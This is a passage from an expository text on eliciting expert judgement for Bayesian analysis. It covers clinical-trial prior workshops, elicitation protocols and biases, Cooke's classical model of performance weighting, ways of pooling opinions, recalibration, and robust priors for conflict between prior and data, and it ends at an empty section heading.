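Later groups have reused the MYPAN method, and their results show that a fitted prior can differ from what the experts seem to believe. In *Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial*, Papadopoulou, Martin and colleagues (2024) asked ten British specialists to compare a newer drug, baricitinib, with the standard one, methotrexate, for juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare disease of muscle and skin. On the first day, the specialists gave an 87% chance that the odds ratio in favour of baricitinib exceeds 1 and a 60% chance that it exceeds 2. After seeing a summary of published results for baricitinib and similar drugs, they raised these figures to 90% and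 70%.

After the specialists saw more evidence, their expected response rate on baricitinib rose from 41% to 55%, but the effective sample size of their prior fell from 30 to 22. The prior therefore contained less information, even though they had become more confident that the drug works.

The prior widens because the revised answers put odds ratios of 1 and 2 fewer standard deviations apart. On the log scale, the two ratios are 0.69 apart. The original answers put 87% of the probability above the first and 60% above the second, which in a normal distribution places them 1.13 and 0.25 standard deviations below the mean. They are 0.87 standard deviations apart (before rounding), so σ is 0.69/0.87 = 0.79. With the revised answers, they are only 0.76 standard deviations apart, and σ grows to 0.92. The new prior describes an effect that is larger but less certain in size. The specialists may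 have believed that, or they may have meant only that they were more confident.

Papadopoulou and colleagues describe the published evidence on these drugs in children as retrospective and uncontrolled, meaning it has no comparison group. If that evidence exaggerates the benefit, the specialists have carried the exaggeration into the prior.

*Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* (Noor, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious workshop, held in London in November 2024. Eleven gastroenterologists gave priors for seven treatments for fistulas, abnormal channels that Crohn's disease can create near the anus. They put the one-year remission rate on placebo at 22%, with a 90% interval from 5% to 46%. The organisers expected the doctors to be most certain about intravenous infliximab, the drug they knew best and the only one with a large enough trial devoted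 to this condition.

Infliximab has the widest prior. Its log-odds ratio against placebo has a mean of 1.90 and a standard deviation of 2.20, and the 90% interval for its remission rate runs from 9% to 96%. The prior for vedolizumab, which the group expected to do no better than placebo, has a standard deviation of only 0.64, so it is about twelve times as precise as the prior for infliximab.

The infliximab prior also implies a 19% chance that the drug is worse than placebo, which is hard to reconcile with the confidence in the drug that Noor and colleagues report. If the doctors had been 99% sure that it beats placebo, the same mean would have given a standard deviation of 0.82. A normal distribution has to be very wide to fit both a large expected effect and a cautious statement about whether there is any effect.

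A prior this wide is also hard to test. The doctors gave a joint prior for a group of drugs that includes guselkumab, and its 90% interval runs from 4% to 82%. A placebo-controlled trial of guselkumab had finished recruiting when Noor and colleagues wrote, but almost any result would be compatible with that interval.

### Asking about outcomes instead of parameters

MYPAN's questions were about remission rates and the difference between them, which are the model's parameters or close to them. Statisticians call this kind of questioning structural elicitation. It works when a parameter has a meaning outside the model, as a remission rate does, but many parameters, such as the coefficients in a regression with several interacting variables, have no such meaning.

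In predictive elicitation, the analyst asks what the expert would expect to observe, then works backwards to a prior on the parameters. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) point out in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* that experts should know their own field's data well even if the parameters mean little to them. But the method takes more time and has to be adapted to each problem.

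Working backwards by hand is rarely possible, so software does it by trial and error. Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, describe a free Python package for this. The analyst chooses a model and a family of priors with adjustable settings λ, such as the mean and standard deviation of each parameter. The program starts with some value of λ, draws parameters from the resulting prior, and simulates outcomes from them. It then computes the same quantities that the expert gave, such as the median and quartiles of the outcome, and measures the total mismatch:

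$$L(\lambda) = \sum_m w_m\, D_m\big(t_m(\lambda),\, \hat{t}_m\big)$$

Here t̂ₘ is the expert's answer to question m, tₘ(λ) is the simulated answer, Dₘ measures how far apart they are, and wₘ is the weight of the question. The program adjusts λ in the direction that reduces L, simulates again, and repeats this hundreds of times.

In Bockting and Bürkner's first demonstration, an imaginary expert gives quartiles for the outcome in three groups and for the share of variation that group membership explains. These twelve numbers must determine seven settings of the priors. Five runs with different random starts all matched the expert's answers and found nearly the same priors. In the second demonstration, a neural network represented the prior, so the prior could take almost any shape. All five runs again matched every answer, but the widths of their priors differed considerably.

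Suppose a doctor expects a patient to recover in 20 days, and expects half of all patients to take between 16.6 and 23.4 days. With normal distributions, this implies a total standard deviation of 5 days, or a variance of 25. That variance is the sum of τ², her uncertainty about the average recovery time, and σ², the variation between patients. Her answers determine only the sum. If τ is 1, then σ² is 24, and her prior for the average carries as much weight as data from σ²/τ² = 24 patients. If τ is 3, then σ² is 16, and her prior carries less weight than data from 2 patients.

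More computing can't show which prior matches the expert's beliefs. Bockting and Bürkner recommend running the program several times and showing her the resulting priors. If she finds some of them implausible, the analyst needs to ask another question. In this example, he could ask her to give a range for the average of a thousand patients, because variation between patients nearly cancels out in such an average. If she finds all of them plausible, he can choose one or average them. An analyst who runs the program only once may never notice the problem, and the weight of the expert's opinion will then depend on a random starting point.

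### Biases and protocols

Even with well-chosen questions, experts make predictable mistakes. Anchoring means staying too close to a number one has just heard. Availability means overestimating how common events are because they come easily to mind, as when a doctor who has just seen a rare side effect judges it common. Overconfidence leads experts to give ranges that are too narrow. Falconer and colleagues cite research in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. In a group, people may also defer to whoever is most senior or talks the most.

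Three established protocols are meant to limit these problems. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first make private judgments. They then discuss their judgments, usually in person, and agree on the distribution that describes what an impartial observer of the discussion would believe.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts answer alone, discuss an anonymized chart of everyone's answers, and then answer again alone (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026, *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*). The analyst combines the second set of answers by a formula, so the experts don't have to agree. For each question, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best estimate, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

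In the Delphi method, the experts usually don't meet. They answer questionnaires over several rounds, and between rounds a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them.

| Problem | SHELF | IDEA | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Experts give plausible limits before a central value | Experts give plausible limits before a best estimate | Experts answer once before seeing any summary, though the summary can then become an anchor |
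| Availability | Experts review a shared file of evidence | Experts review a shared file of evidence | Other people's written reasons may remind experts of cases they forgot |
| Overconfidence | Experts see the fitted curve and can widen it | Experts state how sure they are of their range | Experts see how much others disagree |
| Group pressure | Private judgments come first and a facilitator manages the discussion, but the group must agree | Charts carry no names and final answers are private | Experts stay anonymous throughout |

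Researchers have demonstrated the biases more thoroughly than they have tested the remedies. IDEA's four-part question is one of the better-supported remedies. In experiments, it produced less overconfident ranges than questions that fixed the confidence level in advance. Falconer and colleagues also report that showing experts the fitted distribution improves elicitation. Jiang and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether averaging the experts' lower, best and upper values works as well as averaging their whole distributions. They also cite a finding that years of experience and publication records are poor predictors of accuracy, which undermines the usual way of choosing a panel.

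Other safeguards are based mainly on reasoning from known biases. The MYPAN statisticians asked for a rate that the specialists were 75% sure of exceeding, rather than the chance that the rate lies in a given interval, because the interval's endpoints might act as anchors. The organisers of the Crohn's workshop had each doctor assess six of the seven treatments in random order, so that no treatment would always benefit from practice or suffer from fatigue. Jiang and colleagues recommend charts without names to reduce the influence of seniority. These safeguards are sensible and easy to adopt, but none of the three groups measured whether they made the answers more accurate. Some of the evidence for meeting in person shows that experts engage more and accept the result more readily, not that their answers are more accurate.

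Better tests are hard to run. Mikkola and colleagues say that building a statistical model can take weeks or months, and that a convincing comparison of methods would need many senior experts to build one with unfamiliar tools. For rare diseases, the true answers are unknown, so Jiang and colleagues say they can't compare the protocols' accuracy. They prefer IDEA because it works by video call and doesn't require test questions with known answers, which are hard to find for such diseases.

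These protocols mainly keep experts from misunderstanding the questions and from influencing one another. They protect much less against mistakes the experts already share. Before answering, the MYPAN specialists all heard the same summary of the evidence, which for children consisted of case reports and studies without a control group. If those studies were misleading, the resulting error would have remained in the specialists' answers despite the privacy and the skilled facilitator.

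## Testing experts and weighting their judgments

A good elicitation protocol helps experts say what they believe, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a method for testing this, which he calls the classical model. The analyst asks the experts calibration questions, scores their answers, and gives the best performers the most weight. Analysts have used the method to assess nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and food-borne diseases.

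### The calibration score

For each calibration question, the expert gives three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first (her 5% quantile), a 50% chance of being below the second, and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If her probabilities are right, the true value has a 5% chance of landing in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% in the highest.

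The analyst counts how many true values landed in each bin. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the gap between the observed and expected fractions as

$$D = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

Here N is the number of questions, sₖ is the fraction of true values in bin k, and pₖ is the expected fraction. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. D is zero if the fractions match exactly and grows as they differ more. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. With many independent questions, D follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value.

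Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, each answer ten questions. Ana's true values fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four bins, which gives her a D of 0.89 and a score of 0.83. This is the highest score possible with ten questions, because each bin must hold a whole number of true values. Ben's true values fall 3, 2, 2, 3, which gives him a D of 15.0 and a score of 0.0018. Ana's score is about 460 times Ben's.

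Ben was overconfident. His 90% ranges should have missed about one true value in ten, but they missed six. A calibrated expert would miss six or more only about once in 7,000 tests. The score falls faster and faster as the misses add up:

| True values outside the 90% ranges | Split across the bins | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
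| 6 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 |
| 8 | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 |

The calibration score penalizes underconfidence very little. An expert whose ranges are so wide that they contain all ten true values still scores 0.55, because a calibrated expert has a 35% chance of doing the same. The calibration score therefore can't be the only test, or experts could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

### The information score and the weight

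The information score rewards experts for concentrating their probability. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this range that the expert's bin k takes up, her score for the question is

$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

The analyst then averages the scores over all the questions. For a percentage between 0 and 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15 despite their wider range, because they put 45% of the probability in the two percentage points between 15 and 17.

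An expert's weight is her calibration score times her information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff. If Ana's information score is 0.55 and Ben's is 1.15, their weights are proportional to 0.46 and 0.002, so Ana gets 99.5% of the total even without a cutoff. Ben would need an information score of about 250 to match her. Hanea and Nane found no information score above 3.81 among 322 experts in older studies. In practice, the information score matters only between experts with similar calibration.

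The cutoff is there to keep experts honest. Cooke proves that, with one, an expert can maximise her expected score in the long run only by stating her true beliefs. The proof doesn't determine where to put the cutoff, so the software tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff in turn. Each time, it pools the experts who pass and scores the pool on the calibration questions as if it were one more expert. It then keeps the cutoff that gave the best pool, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

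### How much depends on ten questions

If just one of Ben's six misses had fallen inside his range, giving a split of 2, 3, 2, 3, his score would have been 0.014, nearly eight times as high. With twenty questions and the same proportions, Ana would score 0.62 and Ben 0.0000014, so her lead would grow from a factor of 460 to more than 400,000. An expert's weight therefore depends on the length of the test as well as on her skill.

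Small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane take an expert with a score of 0.83 and change four of his median estimates to equal the true values exactly. His score falls to 0.39, because a true value equal to the median counts as in the bin below it. They also show that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions. They recommend at least 15 questions for most workshops and suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good. But the weights still depend on differences between good scores, so an expert with a score of 0.83 gets about twice the weight of an equally informative expert with 0.39.

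The p-value also assumes the questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score if the questions share a cause. For example, an analyst might ask about flu admissions at ten hospitals in the same winter. If the winter is unusually bad, all ten true values may fall in the expert's top bin, and the expert will score very low because of that one winter.

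### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Once the experts have weights, the analyst combines their distributions. The classical model uses a linear pool, which is a weighted average. The main alternative is a logarithmic pool, which multiplies the distributions together after raising each to the power of its weight:

$$p_{\text{linear}}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(\theta), \qquad p_{\text{log}}(\theta) \propto \prod_i p_i(\theta)^{w_i}$$

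The symbol ∝ means that the analyst rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to one. In a linear pool the weights must also sum to one.

Suppose one engineer gives a pump a 1% chance of failing this year, another gives it a 50% chance, and their judgments have equal weight. The linear pool gives 25.5%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and gives 9.1%. If the first engineer had said 0%, the logarithmic pool would give 0%, whatever the other engineer said.

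A logarithmic pool favours values that all the experts find plausible. This is dangerous when they share an error. Say the true value of some quantity is 10, and sixteen experts have all read the same flawed report, which pushes their estimates up by 1. Each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each states a standard deviation of 0.5 because none of them knows about the flaw. All the pools centre on about 11, but their widths differ:

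| Pool | Standard deviation | Distance from the truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | about 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Logarithmic, weights of 1/16 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Logarithmic, weights of 1 | 0.125 | 8 |

When every expert has a weight of 1, the logarithmic pool adds up their precisions as if each had separate evidence, so every new expert makes the wrong answer look more certain. When the weights sum to 1, the pool doesn't get narrower as experts join, but it still ignores how far apart their estimates are. The linear pool includes that spread, but it doesn't remove the shared error either. If the sixteen experts had agreed exactly, it would have been no wider than one expert's distribution.

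Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling can be defended as a procedure, but not as a way to find the belief that the combined evidence supports. They defend geometric pooling (logarithmic pooling with weights that sum to one) when people share the same information, and multiplicative pooling when people have private information. An analyst rarely knows how much information the experts share, and underestimating it produces the result in the last row of the table.

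Many analysts simply average the experts' quantiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think is very unlikely to contain the true value. Averaging can also distort a single best guess. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533 and the true number was 200, but the median of the linear pool was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

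### The validation record

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Panels of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 calibration questions. Each pool's score was its calibration score multiplied by its information score. Performance weights scored higher in every study but one, a panel of four experts on health insurance for children in Nebraska. On average, their score was 3.4 times as high as that of equal weights.

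This comparison favors performance weights because it tests them on the same questions used to compute them. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke computed the weights from 80% of the questions, scored both pools on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. In this test, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be 0.001. The average ratio of combined scores fell from 3.4 to 1.4.

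All of the remaining advantage came from narrower distributions. The performance-weighted pools were twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only 75% as high. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better in 42 of them, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. They consider this loss modest because a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. They also note that doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% range.

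Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the decision. Someone choosing where to build a hospital may welcome a range half as wide, while someone setting the height of a sea wall may care more about how often the truth lies outside the range. The classical model's own measure of success is the product of the two scores, which fixes the trade-off in advance.

Performance weights also reduce the distance between the pool's median and the true value, although they were not designed to. Across 570 predictions, simply averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for whole distributions and pooling them properly, and a smaller part from testing the experts.

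The method works best when a panel includes a well-calibrated expert. In the 49 studies, the ratio of combined scores averaged 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 when it was lower. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke-style weights to panels of language models and similarly finds the clearest advantage when some members are unreliable.

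### The critics and Cooke's replies

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was the first to ask whether the weights would work on new questions. He removed one calibration question at a time, recomputed the weights, and tested the pool on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but no significant advantage in a larger set of 40.

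Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. Ten tosses give five heads and five tails, so the experts deserve equal weight, and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. Now remove one tail. The remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the pool gives the missing toss only a 32% chance of being tails. Removing a head shifts the pool the other way, so the prediction for each missing toss always comes from a pool that has just shifted away from the right answer. The argument is sound. Holding out two tosses at a time causes a slightly milder version of the same bias, so Colson and Cooke's own test may also understate the advantage of performance weights.

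Cooke also disputes the critics' calculations. He reports that many of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match the published ones, and that he couldn't identify the original study for six of their 28 entries. He found errors in another group's program too, but correcting them didn't always help his case. For a study of the volcano Vesuvius, the faulty program had put performance weights narrowly ahead of equal weights, with a combined score of 0.377 against 0.365. A program that Cooke considers reliable put equal weights clearly ahead, with 0.380 against 0.231.

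A deeper objection is that the differences between experts may be noise, since someone may have been tired or drawn unlucky questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members, a thousand times per study. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others across the questions in a test, although the researchers estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have no real differences. Shuffling can't distinguish a poor expert from a good one who was distracted throughout the test.

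The weights can still be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues computed the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 sets, and seven of them received no weight in some sets and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights, which is what a client gets from a single study.

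Bolger and Rowe argue against unequal weights in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2014), and they say in the title of their follow-up article that only experiments can determine whether such weights are useful. Cooke objects in his reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that they ignored a large public record of expert performance. That record is substantial, but Cooke and his collaborators did much of the analysis.

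Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tried the method on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They found that performance weights can improve on equal weights, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. Equal weights need no test questions, and panels of 5 to 12 people usually capture most of the benefit of averaging. Hemming and colleagues think calibration questions are mainly useful for checking the final pool, whichever weights it uses. This seems right, because an analyst who skips the test won't know if his pool is badly calibrated. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of the 322 experts in older studies had calibration scores below 0.05, as did about 7% of the pools.

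### Investigators forecasting their own trials

All these weights depend on at least one expert on the panel being worth listening to. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the principal investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials to forecast their own results, and 740 (16.7%) replied. Each gave the probability that the trial's main result would be positive, meaning statistically significant in favour of the treatment.

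By June 2019, 104 of these trials had results. The investigators had given a positive result an average probability of 59.6%, but only 43.3% of the trials were positive. Their forecasts of recruitment and timing were even further off. They gave an average probability of 79% to recruiting enough patients and 72% to finishing on time, but only 43% of trials met their recruitment target and 13% finished on time.

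Benjamin and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here fᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50% gives exactly 0.25. The investigators' forecasts of their main results also scored 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.30.

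Their forecasts still contained some information. In a randomly chosen pair of one positive and one non-positive trial, the positive trial had the higher forecast about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The investigators lost this advantage by being too extreme. More than a third of their forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so it beats a forecast of 50% only if such events happen more than 70% of the time.

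The study has several limitations. The investigators who replied may differ from those who didn't, although the two groups had similar publication records. The survey took about five minutes and offered no reward for accuracy, and some investigators may have felt obliged to sound confident about their own trials. These conditions are much worse than those of a two-day elicitation workshop, but experts often give forecasts under similar ones, for example when an investigator applies for funding.

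### Recalibration

People who rank cases well but give the wrong probabilities are good candidates for recalibration. The analyst collects past forecasts and their outcomes, fits a curve that shows how often events happened at each stated probability, and uses the curve to correct new forecasts. A common choice is

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{f}{1-f}$$

where f is the stated probability and q the corrected one. A negative a corrects for optimism, and a b between 0 and 1 makes extreme forecasts more moderate. With invented values of a = −0.7 and b = 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 60%, 50% becomes 33%, and 10% becomes 14%.

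The classical model weights experts' numbers but never changes them, so it can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. Recalibration can correct such an error if past outcomes reveal it.

Recalibration can't improve the ranking, because the curve keeps the forecasts in the same order. Benjamin and colleagues attribute 0.064 of the investigators' Brier score to poor calibration. Recalibration could at most have removed all of that, lowering the score from 0.25 to about 0.19 on these trials. A curve fitted to these trials would probably do worse on new ones.

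Recalibration needs many past forecasts of the same kind. Only 23 of the 104 forecasts were 90% or higher, so even if we pool them, the standard error of their success rate is about 10 percentage points. A single expert would need years to build up such a record. Each investigator in the study gave only one forecast of a main result, so a curve fitted to the study would describe the investigators as a group. Applying it to an individual could make that person's forecast worse. With the invented values above, it would change a realistic investigator's well-founded 60% to 38%.

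The past outcomes must also be representative. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that trials with positive results report sooner, which would make the investigators look more realistic than they are. A curve fitted to the early results would then correct their forecasts too little. Finally, the investigators' errors must stay the same, but investigators who learn that a funder lowers every forecast have a reason to raise theirs.

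### Testing experts where the answers are unknown

Decision-makers consult experts about questions that data can't answer, but can test them only on calibration questions, whose answers can be checked against data. Hanea and Nane describe one of the main assumptions of the classical model as being that experts' performance on the calibration questions predicts their performance on the questions of interest. Researchers can rarely check this assumption, because the answers to the questions of interest seldom become known. Cross-validation only shows that performance on some calibration questions predicts performance on others.

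An analyst can make the assumption more plausible by choosing calibration questions close to the real ones. The best ask for forecasts in the same field. Hanea and Nane imagine weighting experts' forecasts for 2030 by asking them in November 2019 about the share of European children without vaccinations, a month before the official report comes out. Such data may not exist, for example when a parasite infects a new species of oyster, and the analyst then has to ask about other parasites or other oysters. The calibration questions should also have the same format as the real ones. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities depend on each other.

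The answers to the calibration questions are data too, so they can also mislead. Suppose an analyst had tested experts on American vaccination rates in May 2021 and taken the "true" values from the Facebook survey. Experts who believed the survey would have passed and received nearly all the weight, while an expert who allowed for its bias and gave accurate estimates with narrow ranges would have failed. When analysts consult experts to correct a dataset, they have to take the answers to the calibration questions from another source, such as an official count or a small random sample.

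## When the prior and the data disagree

An expert with an excellent record on calibration questions can still be wrong about the question at hand, and a large dataset can also be misleading. When the expert's estimate is far from what the data suggest, ordinary updating averages the two and gives the same margin of error as if they had agreed. An analyst therefore has to check for conflict separately and decide which source to doubt.

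### Measuring the conflict

A prior for an unknown quantity θ also implies a prediction about the data. The analyst gets this prediction by averaging the likelihood over the prior:

$$m(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

In 2006, the statisticians Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov proposed comparing the observed data with this prediction by calculating the probability, under m, of data at least as improbable as those observed. A very small probability indicates a prior-data conflict.

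Suppose an expert's prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurements average 4 with a standard error of 0.5. If the prior is right, the average should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. An average of 4 is 3.6 standard deviations away, and the chance of a result at least that far from 0 is about 1 in 2,900. Standard Bayesian updating still gives the prior a fifth of the weight, so the posterior mean is 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

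A conflict between the prior and the data can also make conclusions sensitive to small changes in the prior. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, study the effect of replacing a small part of the prior and find that the conclusions they consider are stable when there is no conflict but may not be when there is one.

The plain posterior gives a 95% probability to values between 2.32 and 4.08. One of their formulas shows that this probability would fall to 7% if the expert had moved just 1% of her prior probability to a value slightly above 4.08. If the measurements had averaged 0.5 instead of 4, even the most damaging 1% change would have lowered the probability of the corresponding range only to 94%. No expert can state her beliefs to the nearest 1%, so after a conflict the posterior depends on details of the prior that she never really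 considered.

The check can miss an expert's mistake when there are few data. In the MYPAN trial, which ended with 11 children, only an odds ratio below about 0.04 or above about 15 would have counted as surprising at the usual 5% level.

With a lot of data, the check becomes sensitive, but it still can't identify the source of the problem. The prediction m combines the expert's prior with the analyst's likelihood, which usually assumes that the measurements have no bias. A surprising result can mean that either the prior or the likelihood is wrong. If a survey is biased, collecting more responses will make it seem more and more certain that an accurate expert is mistaken.

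### Priors that give way

The posterior mean of 3.2 is the right answer if the expert and the measurements are both as accurate as stated and a 1-in-2,900 coincidence has happened. Usually it's more likely that one of them is less accurate than stated. Statisticians have developed several priors that lose influence when the data contradict them.

A heavy-tailed prior gives more probability to extreme values than a normal distribution does. The Cauchy distribution is a common choice. It has the same bell-like shape in the middle, but its tails fall off so slowly that it has no finite variance. With normal data, the prior moves the peak of the posterior away from the data by the data's variance times the slope of the prior's logarithm. For a N(0, 1) prior, the slope at θ has size θ, so the pull keeps growing with the disagreement. For a Cauchy prior with scale s, it has size

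$$\frac{2\theta}{s^2 + \theta^2}$$

which shrinks toward zero when θ is large. If we give the Cauchy prior the same quartiles as the expert's normal prior, measurements averaging 4 produce a posterior mean of about 3.9. With measurements averaging 10, the normal prior would pull the estimate down to 8, but the Cauchy prior would leave it at about 9.95.

A power prior reduces the expert's influence from the start. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes this method for earlier trials in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The analyst raises the prior built from the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.3, 100 earlier patients count as much as 30 new ones. For a normal prior, the power multiplies the precision, so a power of 0.5 turns N(0, 1) into N(0, 2) and gives a posterior mean of 3.6.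 The FDA calls this static discounting because the discount is the same whether or not the data agree with the prior, so a reliable expert loses as much weight as an unreliable one.

The analyst can also keep the expert's central value but set the prior's standard deviation τ to the value that makes the observed data most probable under m. This is called maximum marginal likelihood, and researchers have also tried it on priors supplied by language models. For a prior centred on 0 and an average y with standard error s, it gives τ² = y² − s², or zero if that is negative. Here τ² = 16 − 0.25 = 15.75, so the prior's standard deviation grows from the expert's 1 to almost 4, and the posterior mean is 3.9.

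With a single estimate, this method can also make an expert look much too certain. If the measurements had averaged 0.4, which is less than their standard error, the formula would set τ to zero. The posterior would then put all its probability on exactly 0, even though the expert never claimed to be certain. The method works better when one prior scale covers many quantities, because a chance result in one of them then matters less.

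The robust mixture prior represents the doubt about the expert explicitly. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that her prior is irrelevant, in which case he would use the much vaguer N(0, 10²). His prior is then

$$0.8 \times N(0, 1) + 0.2 \times N(0, 10^2)$$

Each part predicts the data, and Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the part that predicted them better. The expert's part gives an average of 4 a probability density of 0.00059, and the vague part gives it 0.0368. The new weight on the expert is

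$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.00059}{0.8 \times 0.00059 + 0.2 \times 0.0368} = 0.06$$

Her weight has fallen from 80% to 6%. The posterior means of the two parts are 3.2 and 3.99, so the overall mean is about 3.9.

| Prior | Posterior mean if the measurements average 1 | Posterior mean if they average 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, N(0, 1) | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cauchy with the same quartiles | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Power prior, power 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
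| Width chosen by the data | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| Robust mixture | 0.8 | 3.9 |

When the measurements average 1, the mixture gives almost the same answer as the plain normal prior, which is its main advantage over the power prior. The FDA names the choice of weights as the main difficulty, but the width of the vague part also matters. An analyst who widens it from N(0, 10²) to N(0, 100²) to be cautious raises the weight the expert keeps from 6% to 37%. The wider prior spreads its probability so thinly that it gives little to the observed data, so even an expert who was far off predicts the data about as well.

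### Doubting the data instead

Now suppose the analyst trusts the expert's prior but thinks there is a 20% chance the measurements share a bias b, drawn from N(0, 10²). The measurements then average θ + b plus random error. If there is no bias, the density of the average at 4 is 0.00059, as before. If there is a bias, the variance of the average is 1 + 0.25 + 100 = 101.25, and the density at 4 is 0.0366.

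By the same calculation, the probability that the measurements are sound falls from 80% to 6%. The posterior mean is 3.2 if they are sound and 0.04 if they are biased, because biased measurements contain almost no information about θ. The overall mean is about 0.2.

Both calculations use the same expert prior, measurements and 20% doubt. One gives 3.9 and the other 0.2 only because the analyst allowed a different source to be wrong in each.

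Standard robust priors all account for errors by the expert but not for misleading data. They loosen the prior and leave the likelihood as it is, which makes sense when the data are trustworthy. But when the data are misleading, the expert's judgment is needed, and these priors discard it. For example, a doctor may believe that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, while hospital records show asthmatics surviving it more often. Under a robust prior, this sharp conflict would count as evidence against the doctor.

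An analyst can allow for both errors by giving each an independent 20% chance. The posterior probability is then 45% that only the expert was wrong, 44% that only the measurements were, 8% that both were, and 3% that neither was. Reporting only the posterior mean of about 2.1 would be misleading, because the posterior has one peak near 0 and another near 4, and its density at 2 is less than a tenth of its density at 4.

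The measurements barely help determine which source is wrong. The two explanations, a biased dataset and a mistaken expert, started with the same probability, and both predict an average of 4 about equally well. If the analyst had initially thought a biased dataset twice as probable as a mistaken expert, he would still think so after seeing the measurements. The same identification problem keeps an expert's weight from reaching zero when data may be biased.

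### Evidence that can break the tie

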